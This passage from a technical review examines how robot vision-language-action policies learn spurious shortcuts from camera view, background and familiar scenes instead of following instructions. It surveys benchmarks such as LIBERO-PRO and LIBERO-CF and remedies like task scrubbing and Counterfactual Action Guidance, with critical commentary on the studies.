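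Later tests apply the idea to other combinations. *MESA* (2026) includes 20 tasks made from familiar parts. In one, the policy has to put a cup on the left-hand side of a dish drainer after learning from demonstrations that used the right-hand side. A policy that responds only to "cup" and "dish drainer" will put it on the wrong side. In the real-robot experiment of *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), π0.5 learned to put each of four coloured cubes on the plate of the same colour, with 20 demonstrations per colour. The other 12 pairings of cube and plate appeared only in the tests. With the same demonstrations, a training method called CRAFT led to more successes on those pairings than ordinary fine-tuning did, so the training method matters even when the data leave out most combinations.

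Gao and colleagues' simulations suggest a way to collect data that breaks such links without recording every combination. For two features with ten possible values each, covering all 100 combinations took at least 100 changes to the scene. Changing the features alternately, so that each new scene kept one value from the previous scene, took about 20 changes and often worked nearly as well. This shorter procedure depends on the policy being able to recombine what it has seen, which failed in the five-object task. Testing the policy on a few pairings left out of the demonstrations would therefore be a sensible check before relying on it.

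## Camera view and background as cues for the task

Training data can regularly pair a task with the same camera angle or tablecloth, just as it can pair an object's name with the same location. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this problem in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of over a million robot recordings made up of many sub-datasets. The Bridge sub-dataset includes the task "put the spoon on the towel", and RT-1 is the only sub-dataset that includes picking up a Coke can. In a simulated scene that resembled RT-1, Xing and colleagues told three OXE-trained policies to put the spoon on the towel. All three consistently went for the Coke can.

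The two sub-datasets differ in robot, camera angle and background, so this demonstration cannot show which difference misled the policies. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which cues policies learn from OXE. For their other experiments, they built small datasets and chose the cue themselves.

### Clusters in a large dataset

Xing and colleagues describe OXE as *fragmented*, meaning it consists of tight clusters of similar scenes with gaps between them. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks.

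The researchers measured fragmentation in 27 sub-datasets used to train several well-known policies. Pretrained vision networks converted the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, and a formula turned the distance between any two lists into a similarity score from 0 to 1. An adjustable setting determines how close two images must be to count as similar. *Diversity* is 1 divided by the average similarity of two images from the same sub-dataset. If a sub-dataset had eight equally common scenes that looked nothing alike, two random images would match one time in eight, and its diversity would be 8. *Disparity* is 1 divided by the average similarity of images from different sub-datasets.

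All the robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. By a loose standard of similarity, the robot sub-datasets resembled one another more than the image collections did, since most show a robot at an indoor table. They resembled one another less when the standard was strict, because scenes in one sub-dataset rarely had a close match in another.

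Clusters are harmful when they coincide with tasks. In the Language Table sub-dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it gave no clue to the right action. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, human activity altered the background over time, and those changes coincided with changes in task.

### How much the camera view reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues use information theory to connect fragmentation with spurious cues. Let *u* be the object that the robot should take, together with its instruction, and let *v* be the camera viewpoint. The *entropy* H of a factor is the uncertainty about it in bits. It is 0 for a factor with one possible value and 2 for a factor with four equally likely values. The *mutual information* I(*u*, *v*) is the number of bits by which knowing the viewpoint reduces the uncertainty about the object. The normalised version is

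2 × I(*u*, *v*) ÷ (H(*u*) + H(*v*)),

which ranges from 0, when the two factors are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

Suppose that two sub-datasets of equal size share no objects and no viewpoints, and that within each of them the viewpoint is unrelated to the object. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from and nothing more. That is a choice between two equally likely options, so I(*u*, *v*) = 1 bit. The uncertainty about the object consists of the same 1 bit plus the average uncertainty within the two sub-datasets:

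H(*u*) = 1 + (H(*u*₁) + H(*u*₂)) ÷ 2.

The same reasoning gives H(*v*). If C is the sum of all four entropies within the sub-datasets, then H(*u*) + H(*v*) = 2 + C/2, and the normalised value is 2 ÷ (2 + C/2), or 4 ÷ (C + 4).

| Contents of each sub-dataset | C | Shared information | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, one viewpoint | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 |
| Four objects, four viewpoints | 8 bits | 1 bit | 1/3 |
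| One viewpoint; half the recordings show its own object, half show a third object common to both | 2 bits | 0.5 bit | 0.4 |

Xing and colleagues conclude from the formula that a lack of diversity strengthens spurious correlations. But going from one object and viewpoint to four of each leaves the shared information at 1 bit, and the normalised value falls only because the total uncertainty grows. The policy can still infer from the camera view which four of the eight objects to expect, so diversity alone has not removed the shortcut.

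Diversity may also help by making the view less predictive of the object. With one object per sub-dataset, the view is enough to predict which object the demonstrator will take. With four, the view supplies only 1 of the 3 bits needed to identify the object, so the policy has to get the rest from the instruction. The instruction alone is enough to identify the object, but the policy may keep using both. In the five-object picking study, the policy still failed on object-region pairings left out of training, even though each object appeared in several regions.

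Adding a third object that both cameras record reduces the shared information itself. In the last row of the table, the third object accounts for half of all recordings and the other two for a quarter each, which makes H(*u*) 1.5 bits. Once we know the viewpoint, two equally likely objects remain, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The viewpoint therefore supplies 0.5 bit, and the normalised value is 2 × 0.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.4. (The formula 4 ÷ (C + 4) does not apply here because the sub-datasets overlap.)

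For overlapping sub-datasets in general, Xing and colleagues derive only an upper limit, which is 0.6 in this example. Their proof assumes that an object found in both sub-datasets gives no information about the viewpoint, which is true only if the object is equally common in both. Suppose that two sub-datasets both contain a cup, a bowl, a left view and a right view. In one, 90% of recordings are of the cup and 90% use the left view. In the other, 90% are of the bowl and 90% use the right view. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the true normalised value is about 0.32. A policy that takes the cup whenever it sees the left view would match 82% of the left-view demonstrations, so a few recordings of the rarer combinations are not enough to remove the correlation between object and viewpoint.

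The calculation also leaves out how easily a policy can learn from each factor. In OXE, instructions from different sub-datasets are closer together in feature space than the images are, and Xing and colleagues suspect that policies learn first from the factor with the larger differences. Suppose a linear policy receives the instruction as +1 or −1 and the viewpoint as +10 or −10, and both predict the action perfectly. Standard training from zero weights raises the viewpoint's weight ten times as fast. Because the viewpoint's values are also ten times as large, the viewpoint ends up supplying about 99% of the prediction. This could explain why the policies ignored the spoon instruction, although Xing and colleagues worked out the argument only for linear models.

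### Swapped viewpoints in simulation

In a controlled test, Xing and colleagues tied the camera angle to the task in LIBERO-Spatial. They removed the second bowl from the scenes and varied the remaining bowl's starting position by task. Each of the two sub-datasets paired its own set of bowl positions with its own range of camera angles. Each task had 200 demonstrations. In the tests, they swapped the two ranges and recorded whether the arm reached for a position associated with the camera angle. Because the scene had only one bowl, a policy using this shortcut would move the gripper to an empty place rather than to a wrong object.

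They tested three policies: a diffusion policy without instructions, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0. Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, could take all three from complete reliance on the shortcut and no successful trials to some success. Reliance on the shortcut weakened before the successes began, so a policy could stop following the camera angle and still be unable to do the task. Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset also helped the two VLAs, but it did not reduce the diffusion policy's reliance on the shortcut, perhaps because that policy had no instruction to follow instead. Because the experimenters searched for the angles at which each policy's behaviour changed, the results show which changes help, but not how much they would help with ordinary robot data.

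In one experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own, and MiniVLA's success on the swapped combinations fell to zero. The view supplies all 3.3 bits needed to identify the task when each task has its own viewpoint, but only 1 bit when five tasks share each of two viewpoints. An engineer who moves the camera each time a new task begins could create the same problem by accident.

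### A bridging object on a real robot

The real-robot test did include a wrong object to grasp. The left camera recorded an arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera recorded it putting a snack bag there. Each task had 20 demonstrations, all with both bags on the table. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, then gave it each instruction with the view from the camera used for the other task.

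They compared two remedies. The first added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both camera positions, as a "bridge" between the sub-datasets. The second used ZeroNVS, a network that generates new views of a scene, to produce a synthetic version of each image from the other camera's position.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
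| With the third object | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

These success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20, with ten trials for each of the two swapped combinations. The shortcut degree is the average score that human evaluators gave after watching a video of each trial. They gave 1 if the robot clearly performed the other task, 0 if it attempted the requested one, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, for example if it headed for a point between the two objects. A degree of 0.6 could therefore mean 12 clear errors in 20 trials, or fewer clear errors and some unclear trials.

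The bridging object worked better than the calculation would suggest. If that object made up half of each sub-dataset, half a bit of shared information would remain. Some of the improvement may have come from more demonstrations and a third instruction to distinguish. Adding the same number of recordings from only one camera would have tested this.

*LangForce* (2026) recommends collecting ambiguous scenes, in which the image alone does not determine the instruction. The objects were ambiguous on the table with two bags, but the camera angle still revealed which bag to take, so the viewpoint and background have to be ambiguous too. *LangForce* also cautions that broader data may not be enough, because a policy can still learn to rely on local links between scene and task.

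### Swapping objects in existing images

When new recordings are impractical, editing the old ones may help. Xing and colleagues made another pair of real-robot datasets in which a banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth in the left camera's view, and a watermelon always appeared without the cloth in the right camera's view. A program cut the target out of each image, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in its place. It then added the original fruit elsewhere in the scene as a distractor. At test time both fruits were on the table, and the instruction named the one that had not been paired with that background and view in the original recordings.

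Object swapping lowered π0's shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulated scenes based on Bridge and RT-1. Xing and colleagues did not assess task success in these tests because clean cutting and pasting was too difficult across such different scenes. The original real-robot demonstrations had only one fruit on the table, while the edited images had two, so the edits both broke the link with the background and gave the policy practice at choosing between objects. The experiment does not separate these effects.

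Edited images can also do harm. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, warn that naively mixing real and synthetic images can corrupt a policy's learning signal. Xing and colleagues have not shown that their edits work on a dataset as large as OXE, where cost and image errors would be bigger problems.

They do find some indirect support in how other developers use OXE. The RT-X policies were trained on only 11 selected sub-datasets, and later work improved performance by giving less weight to fragmented sub-datasets. The developers of π0.5 largely avoided OXE and varied chosen factors in their own recordings. But these policies also differ in many other ways, so their success is weak evidence for any particular rule about data.

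### Different policies trained on the same data

If the dataset alone determined the shortcut, all policies trained on it should make the same error. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested this by repeating the two-viewpoint LIBERO experiment with more VLAs. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper, when it first closed, was nearer to the bowl position that belonged to the other task. They also built a simulated task in which a two-armed robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. The background was always brown for the left-hand mat and white for the right-hand one during training, and the tests swapped them. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the LIBERO rows using the largest difference in viewpoint:

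| Policy and cue | Success, familiar pairings | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut rate, swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, camera view | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0, background | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5, camera view | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5, background | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA, camera view | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, background | 98% | 5% | 0% |

SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than the other two models, but it still failed at least 90% of the swapped trials. Its resistance to shortcuts also varied with the cue. In the five-object picking study, SmolVLA almost never reached an object in an unfamiliar place. In a real-robot test by Gerigk and colleagues, it had to put a cup on the left or right target. When the cup's colour was the only cue paired with the task in training, SmolVLA showed no shortcut behaviour in the swapped trials. When a blue towel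 in the background was also paired with one of the tasks, it used the hand associated with the cue in 27.5% of swapped trials.

Part of the difference between policies comes from the vision-language model inside them. Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, and this variant was the most prone to the shortcut. A variant with Qwen2.5-VL also took the shortcut often, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the models tested. To see where the error arose, they blocked the action-producing part of each network from using image or language information, one layer at a time. In the early layers, image information shifted the internal representation towards the action associated with the camera view. In SmolVLA's later layers, the instruction shifted it back. This correction was weak or reversed in the policies that took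 the shortcut.

Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, trains the policy against an adversary that is trained to predict the task from the visual features. Wen and colleagues also used an adversary, but to prevent copying. In the LIBERO test with swapped views, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. SmolVLA's success rate rose from 10% to 73%. The method was less reliable for π0.5. The policy from one of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and average success on the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

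A new classifier trained after task scrubbing could still identify the task from the images, so scrubbing does not erase the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think it works by keeping the visual features changing during training, which leaves the instruction as the more stable cue. They chose the strength of the scrubbing for each policy by checking its performance on swapped pairings. An engineer who has not yet discovered the misleading cue could not run this check, and there is no reliable way to set the strength from familiar pairings alone. Gerigk and colleagues also tested only pairs of tasks.

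*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to predict a summary of the coming video frames that stays the same when the viewpoint, lighting or background changes. In the paper's version of the LIBERO viewpoint test, an ordinary policy had a shortcut degree of 0.73 and never succeeded, while the new policy had a shortcut degree of 0.05 and succeeded in 58% of trials. Only the new policy was trained on additional recordings with altered viewpoints and backgrounds, so this comparison does not show how much the prediction itself contributed.

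### Recording with a moving camera

The robot tests of bridging used only a few dozen demonstrations. *The Moving Eye*, the study that exposed a policy's reliance on a fixed pen holder, examined camera variety with 2,400 training recordings of the pen task and 400 test trials. A second robot arm held the camera. For some recordings, it held the camera still but chose different positions for different groups of recordings. For others, it moved the camera continuously while the first arm worked. All the tests below used a moving camera, and the policy was a version of GR00T:

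| Training recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All with a moving camera | 54.8% |
| Half moving, half still | 83.3% |
| One quarter moving, three quarters still | 89.0% |
| All with a still camera in varied positions | 80.5% |

Training only with a moving camera gave the worst result, even though the tests also used one. *The Moving Eye* attributes this to images that varied too much for the policy to learn from easily. Three other types of policy also did better with a mixture than with varied still cameras alone. The best proportion differed between them, and each reported gain uses the proportion that worked best for that policy, so the gains may be smaller in a new test.

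These results support varying the camera, but they do not directly test the rule about breaking links between view and task. The pen task was always the same, so the policy could not have used the view to determine which object to take. An unfamiliar view can also make a policy misjudge where the pen is, even if the policy has not learned to infer the task from the view.

The comparison with a shifted pen holder has a similar problem. Success fell from 95.0% to 71.9% for a policy trained with still cameras, but only from 91.9% to 90.6% for one trained on the mixture. The mixed data also varied the holder's position more, which could explain the smaller drop even if the moving camera had no effect.

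A further test in *The Moving Eye* comes closer to the bridging idea. The paper trained a policy to pick up five kinds of object, including a watch and a roll of tape, from recordings by a single fixed camera. When tested with a moving camera, the policy succeeded in 43% of trials. A second policy, trained on an equal mix of such recordings and pen recordings with varied and moving views, succeeded in 83%. It had seen the five objects only from the fixed camera, so some of what it learned about viewpoints from the pen carried over to them.

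## Familiar scenes that outweigh the instruction

In the viewpoint and background experiments, researchers built a misleading cue into the data and then trained policies on it. Other tests start with policies already trained on LIBERO and change the scene or the instruction. LIBERO's standard evaluation repeats the training tasks with only slightly different starting positions for the objects. In most suites, the arrangement of objects also differs from task to task, so a policy can often select the right behavior without the instruction.

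### Five kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested three VLAs on 40 LIBERO tasks, changing one aspect of each task at a time and running 50 trials per task. The table averages their success rates over the 40 tasks:

| What changed | Example | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Object's appearance | A red cup becomes blue | 96% | 90% | 96% |
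| Wording | "Pick up the bottle" becomes "grab the bottle" | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Surroundings | A different workspace | 68% | 41% | 52% |
| Objects' positions | The cup moves relative to the plate | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| The task itself | "Pick up the bottle" becomes "pick up the bowl" | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The new tasks used only actions and objects from the training set. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on the standard tests mostly reflect memorised movements.

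The 21% for π0.5 is an average over 40 tasks, and after the objects moved it scored zero on 25 of them and at least 88% on seven others. For example, it put the barbecue sauce in the basket every time but never the milk. Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units (presumably metres), and π0.5 beyond 0.4. Some large shifts may make the task impossible for any policy. *RageVLA* (2026), which also ran the test with increasing distances, counts a trial as infeasible if the object starts more than 85.5 cm from the robot's base or the basket is off the table.

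The language results are also in some doubt. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) uses a corrected version of LIBERO-PRO that delivers the changed instruction to the policy, which suggests that the original sometimes delivered the old one. Zhou and colleagues' figures fit this suspicion, since π0 had exactly the same success rate with the reworded instruction as with the original on nine of the ten long tasks. If the policies did receive the old instructions, the high scores for rewording and the near-zero scores for new tasks are weak evidence of how they use language. However, the general pattern of failure seems to persist after the correction, since *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* also finds it in GR00T N1.7, a newer VLA.

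### A missing object and a string of random letters

In one episode, Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, and the arm still followed nearly the same path and made a grasping motion where there was no object. In another, they replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. It made the same movement when they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup.

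Zhou and colleagues present these as illustrations and do not say how often each behaviour occurred. The nonsense instruction is the weaker evidence, because no action is correct and the usual task is a reasonable guess. The empty grasp is stronger evidence, since the camera images showed that the object was gone. But no demonstration showed the robot what to do about a missing object, and behavioural cloning doesn't teach a policy to stop and report a problem. The episodes also don't show whether the scene or the wording triggered the remembered movement.

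The policies still relied on their cameras, though, rather than simply replaying a recording. When *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. When it blacked out the fixed camera but left the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of trials. A policy may therefore recognise a scene, start a familiar reach and use the wrist camera to correct the last few centimetres. If the object is far from its usual place, that correction may come too late.

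### Rewording a request and replacing it

LIBERO-Plus covers seven kinds of change, including object layout and language. To change the layout, Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects or moved the target, while preserving any relation the instruction mentioned, such as "next to the cookie box". To change the language, they added irrelevant words, made the instruction harder to reason through, or replaced names with descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate.

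They tested ten policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a faster and more precise way of producing actions. Four of them scored as follows:

| Policy | Original tasks | Changed layout | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

(The "OpenVLA" in LIBERO-PRO scored 97% on the original tasks, so it may have been the OFT version.)

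For five of the ten policies, adding unfamiliar objects lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that the policies learned the target's location instead of its identity. This is plausible, but some of the drop may come from failed reaches, as in the five-object picking study.

Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average across the ten policies, and by 50 for OpenVLA, so their description of the policies as largely insensitive to wording is too strong as a general claim. The effect depended on whether a policy needed the words to identify the task. In the final benchmark, which leaves out tasks that most policies solved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of reworded LIBERO-Object tasks but only 53.2% of reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share a scene that doesn't indicate which task to perform.

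Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instruction altogether:

| Policy and input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with instruction | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, images only | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0, with instruction | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0, images only | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
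| π0.5, with instruction | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5, images only | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored almost exactly 10% on LIBERO-Goal, which is what a robot would score by always performing the same one of its ten tasks. Their high scores on other tests without an instruction show that the scene alone often identifies the task. π0 did much worse without an instruction, either because it relied more on the words or because the blank input disrupted it.

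Fei and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenVLA-OFT but reported a significant drop only on the long tasks. This is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share the same scene.

A policy that scores well without an instruction might still follow one that conflicts with the usual task. To test this, Fei and colleagues replaced the target in LIBERO-Object instructions with another item already in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, with the largest drop for OpenVLA-OFT. In the episodes they show, the robot performed the original task. When asked for the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, and in a scene where the butter was the usual target, it picked up the butter when asked for the tomato sauce.

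More varied training data helped with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further recordings with altered scenes and wording, and its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score on reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks rose less, from 47.6% to 55.1%. The extra recordings included added objects but no moved targets, because the program that generated them could not produce reliable demonstrations with moved targets.

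### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang, Feng and colleagues turned the replaced-target test into a benchmark called LIBERO-CF. CF stands for "counterfactual", which here means a request the robot could carry out in a familiar layout but which the training data for that scene rarely or never included. The benchmark has 50 tasks. In 15, the target is an object that was previously only background; in 10, the instruction names a different object; 10 are longer tasks with new targets; and 15 involve objects absent from the LIBERO training data. Each policy had 50 trials per task.

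The benchmark scores following a request separately from completing it. The *grounding rate* is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the requested object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues calculate both figures a second time for the task that the robot had learned in that scene. The averages below include X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters:

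| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed request | Touched usual object | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

Contact is a lenient measure of grounding because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. This must have happened in some of π0's trials on the background-object tasks, since the two contact rates add up to 108%.

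The last column helps explain the failures by showing that OpenVLA-OFT competently finished the wrong task in more than three-quarters of trials. If a new request merely confused the policy, we would expect the robot to hesitate, wander or miss. LIBERO-PRO's success rates cannot distinguish those failures from finishing the wrong task.

Fang, Feng and colleagues then removed the usual target from the scenes with background-object requests, leaving the request unchanged:

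| Policy | Touched requested object: usual target present | Usual target removed | Completed request: usual target present | Usual target removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |

Removing the familiar object doubled average success, from 20% to 40%. If unfamiliarity were the main problem, success should have fallen, because the removal made the scene less like the training data. The result also counts against the idea that the robot always repeated the old movement, since it would then have kept reaching for the empty spot. The familiar object seems to have drawn the arm away from a target that the policy could sometimes find. But fewer objects also mean fewer ways to go wrong, and removing an unrelated object as a control would show how much that mattered.

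Removing the usual object does not solve every problem. π0 then touched the requested object in 92.7% of trials but completed the task in only 51.1%, so much of its remaining difficulty was with movement. OpenVLA-OFT seldom touched the right object even without its usual target nearby, which points to weak grounding, a tendency to keep following the old path, or both. The grasp positions of π0.5 suggest that the scene and the instruction compete to influence where it reaches. With the usual instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With a new request, they spread over both objects, and with no instruction, they were mostly around the usual one.

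### Counterfactual Action Guidance

Fang, Feng and colleagues' remedy, *Counterfactual Action Guidance* (CAG), amplifies whatever effect the instruction has on the policy. At each step, the system predicts one action chunk from the images and the instruction, and another from the images without the instruction. It subtracts the second from the first to estimate the instruction's effect, multiplies the difference by a number ω, and adds the result to the prediction from images alone:

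action = vision-only action + ω × (action with instruction − vision-only action).

The weight ω multiplies the instruction's effect on the predicted movement, and ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy. In an invented example, the policy's vision-only prediction moves the hand 8 cm to the right, towards the usual can. With the instruction to take a can on the left, the policy moves the hand only 2 cm to the right, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the left. With ω = 1.5, that shift grows to 9 cm, and the hand moves 1 cm to the left. If the instruction had no effect on the policy's prediction, changing ω would not change the movement.

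The vision-only prediction can come from the same policy with a blank instruction, which requires no training, or from a separate policy trained without instructions. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 improved with both versions:

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed request | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| With CAG, same policy | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| With CAG, separate policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

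Without training, grounding improves by 9.7 percentage points and success by 3.6. With the separate policy, they improve by 15.5 and 8.5 points. Even then, π0.5 completed the old task more often than the requested one. For OpenVLA-OFT, the separate policy cut completions of the old task from 78.6% to 41.0%, but success on the new requests reached only 2.1%.

Image generators commonly get both predictions from a single model trained with the instruction randomly left out. When a robot policy was trained this way, success on the background-object tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, because the policy learned to rely even more on the scene. Larger values of ω reduce the scene's influence but eventually make the movements inaccurate. Fang, Feng and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. They chose these values because they gave the best performance, so the reported gains may be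 somewhat optimistic.

They also tested CAG with a separate vision-only policy on a real arm in six scenes. Each scene had one usual task with 20 demonstrations and two alternatives with one demonstration each, or none if the objects were new. Average grounding rose by 9.4 points and success by 17.2. These averages include the usual tasks, which π0.5 already did well. On the 12 alternative requests alone, CAG raised the number of trials in which the robot went for the right target from 81 to 96 out of 120, and the number of successes from 46 to 73.

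CAG helped more in some scenes than in others. When asked for the mustard, π0.5 took the roll of tape from its usual task in three of ten trials, but with CAG it always went for the mustard. In another scene, π0.5 had learned to take the middle of three identical cups in a row. When asked for the left cup, it still went for the middle one in eight of ten trials, and in seven of ten with CAG.

Two scenes that the averages leave out involved longer tasks. In one, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked for only the apple, π0.5 added the banana in eight of ten trials, compared with three with CAG. But when the instruction reversed the order of the fruit, successes fell from five to four with CAG. In the other scene, the robot poured drinks, and CAG did not change the number of successes on either alternative request. Fang, Feng and colleagues nevertheless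 describe success as improving across all the long tasks.

A few demonstrations can improve success more than CAG does. On four of the real-robot requests, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the requested task and 22 of 40 with two demonstrations of each. Adding CAG raised these figures to 8 without demonstrations and 30 with them. CAG cannot give a policy a skill it lacks. It also increases the time to compute each action chunk from 80 milliseconds to about 130, and the version with a separate policy nearly doubles the memory required.

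### Scores of newer models

Later policies do much better on several of these changes. *RageVLA*, whose policy was trained on deliberately altered data, reports 94% on a LIBERO-PRO suite in which objects swap places. Learned policies therefore do not have to score near zero when object positions change.

*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall LIBERO-Plus scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt, a newer VLA. VLANeXt's developers compared many designs and kept the one with the best LIBERO-Plus success rate, so its score is not an independent test of robustness. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy scored 87.8% overall and 91.2% when instructions were reworded, but acknowledges that large rearrangements of the scene remain a problem.

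These totals do not show whether a policy would follow a new request. LIBERO-Plus rewords instructions without ever changing the task, so a policy that ignores the words and performs the usual task loses no points. This may be why π0.5 scores 85.7% there but completes only 13.2% of the requests in LIBERO-CF, although the two results may come from differently trained versions of the model.

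## Attending to the right object and reaching for the wrong place

When a robot reaches for the place where an object was during training, it may have failed to find the object in its new place, or it may have found it and gone to the old place anyway. The arm's movement looks the same in both cases. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined the policies' internals to tell the two apart. They first had to establish whether the scene or the instruction was sending the arm to the old place.

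### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

The researchers used five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction, as LIBERO-PRO does. Five of the six VLAs closed the gripper at the requested object's training location in 796 of 800 episodes, although another object was now there, and never reached the requested one. π0.5 did this in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42. In 14 of those 42, the object had moved to a spot where other tasks' targets stood during training, so the policy could have gone there without locating it. Excluding these 14 leaves 28 episodes, and the same count was 29 when the researchers repeated the episodes.

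The swap does not reveal which cue misled the policies, because the object's training location was also where the arm had always reached in that scene. A further test therefore kept the scene and requested a different object in it. Suppose that the soup stood on the right in all the soup demonstrations, with the milk at the back, and that the milk stood on the left in all the milk demonstrations. In the soup scene, the instruction now asks for the milk. A *scene shortcut* ("in this scene, reach right") leads to the soup. An *instruction shortcut* ("for milk, reach left") leads to whatever is on the left. Only a policy that locates the milk reaches to the back. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes where these three places differed:

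| Policy | Usual target's place | Requested object's training location | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

The top three policies, including TurboVLA, a small model built for speed, mostly follow the scene. The π models respond to the new instruction but go where the named object used to be.

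*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern for π0.5. Asked for another object in LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 went for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of trials and the requested object in 13.0%. On a real robot, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. LIBERO-Object's ten targets are split evenly between two training locations, so many new requests name an object with the same training location as the usual target. Both shortcuts then lead to the same object. But when the locations differ, the instruction shortcut should often lead to a third object, and π0.5 almost never went for one in Jiang and colleagues' trials. The two groups may have tested versions of π0.5 that had learned different shortcuts.

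A policy that relies on the instruction shortcut still uses its cameras to guide its reach, rather than blindly replaying recorded movements. In nine trials for *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, the experimenters swapped two objects and also shifted the one that now stood near the training location. π0.5 adjusted its reach to the shifted object every time, although the instruction named the other one.

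### Attention from the object's name

These policies process their inputs as *tokens*, lists of numbers that each represent a small piece of the input. π0.5 divides each camera image into 256 patches with one token each, and has more tokens for the words of the instruction and the actions it is producing. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and these weights are its *attention*. If the tokens for "wine bottle" give a high weight to the patches that show the bottle, the network has probably linked the name to the right part of the image.

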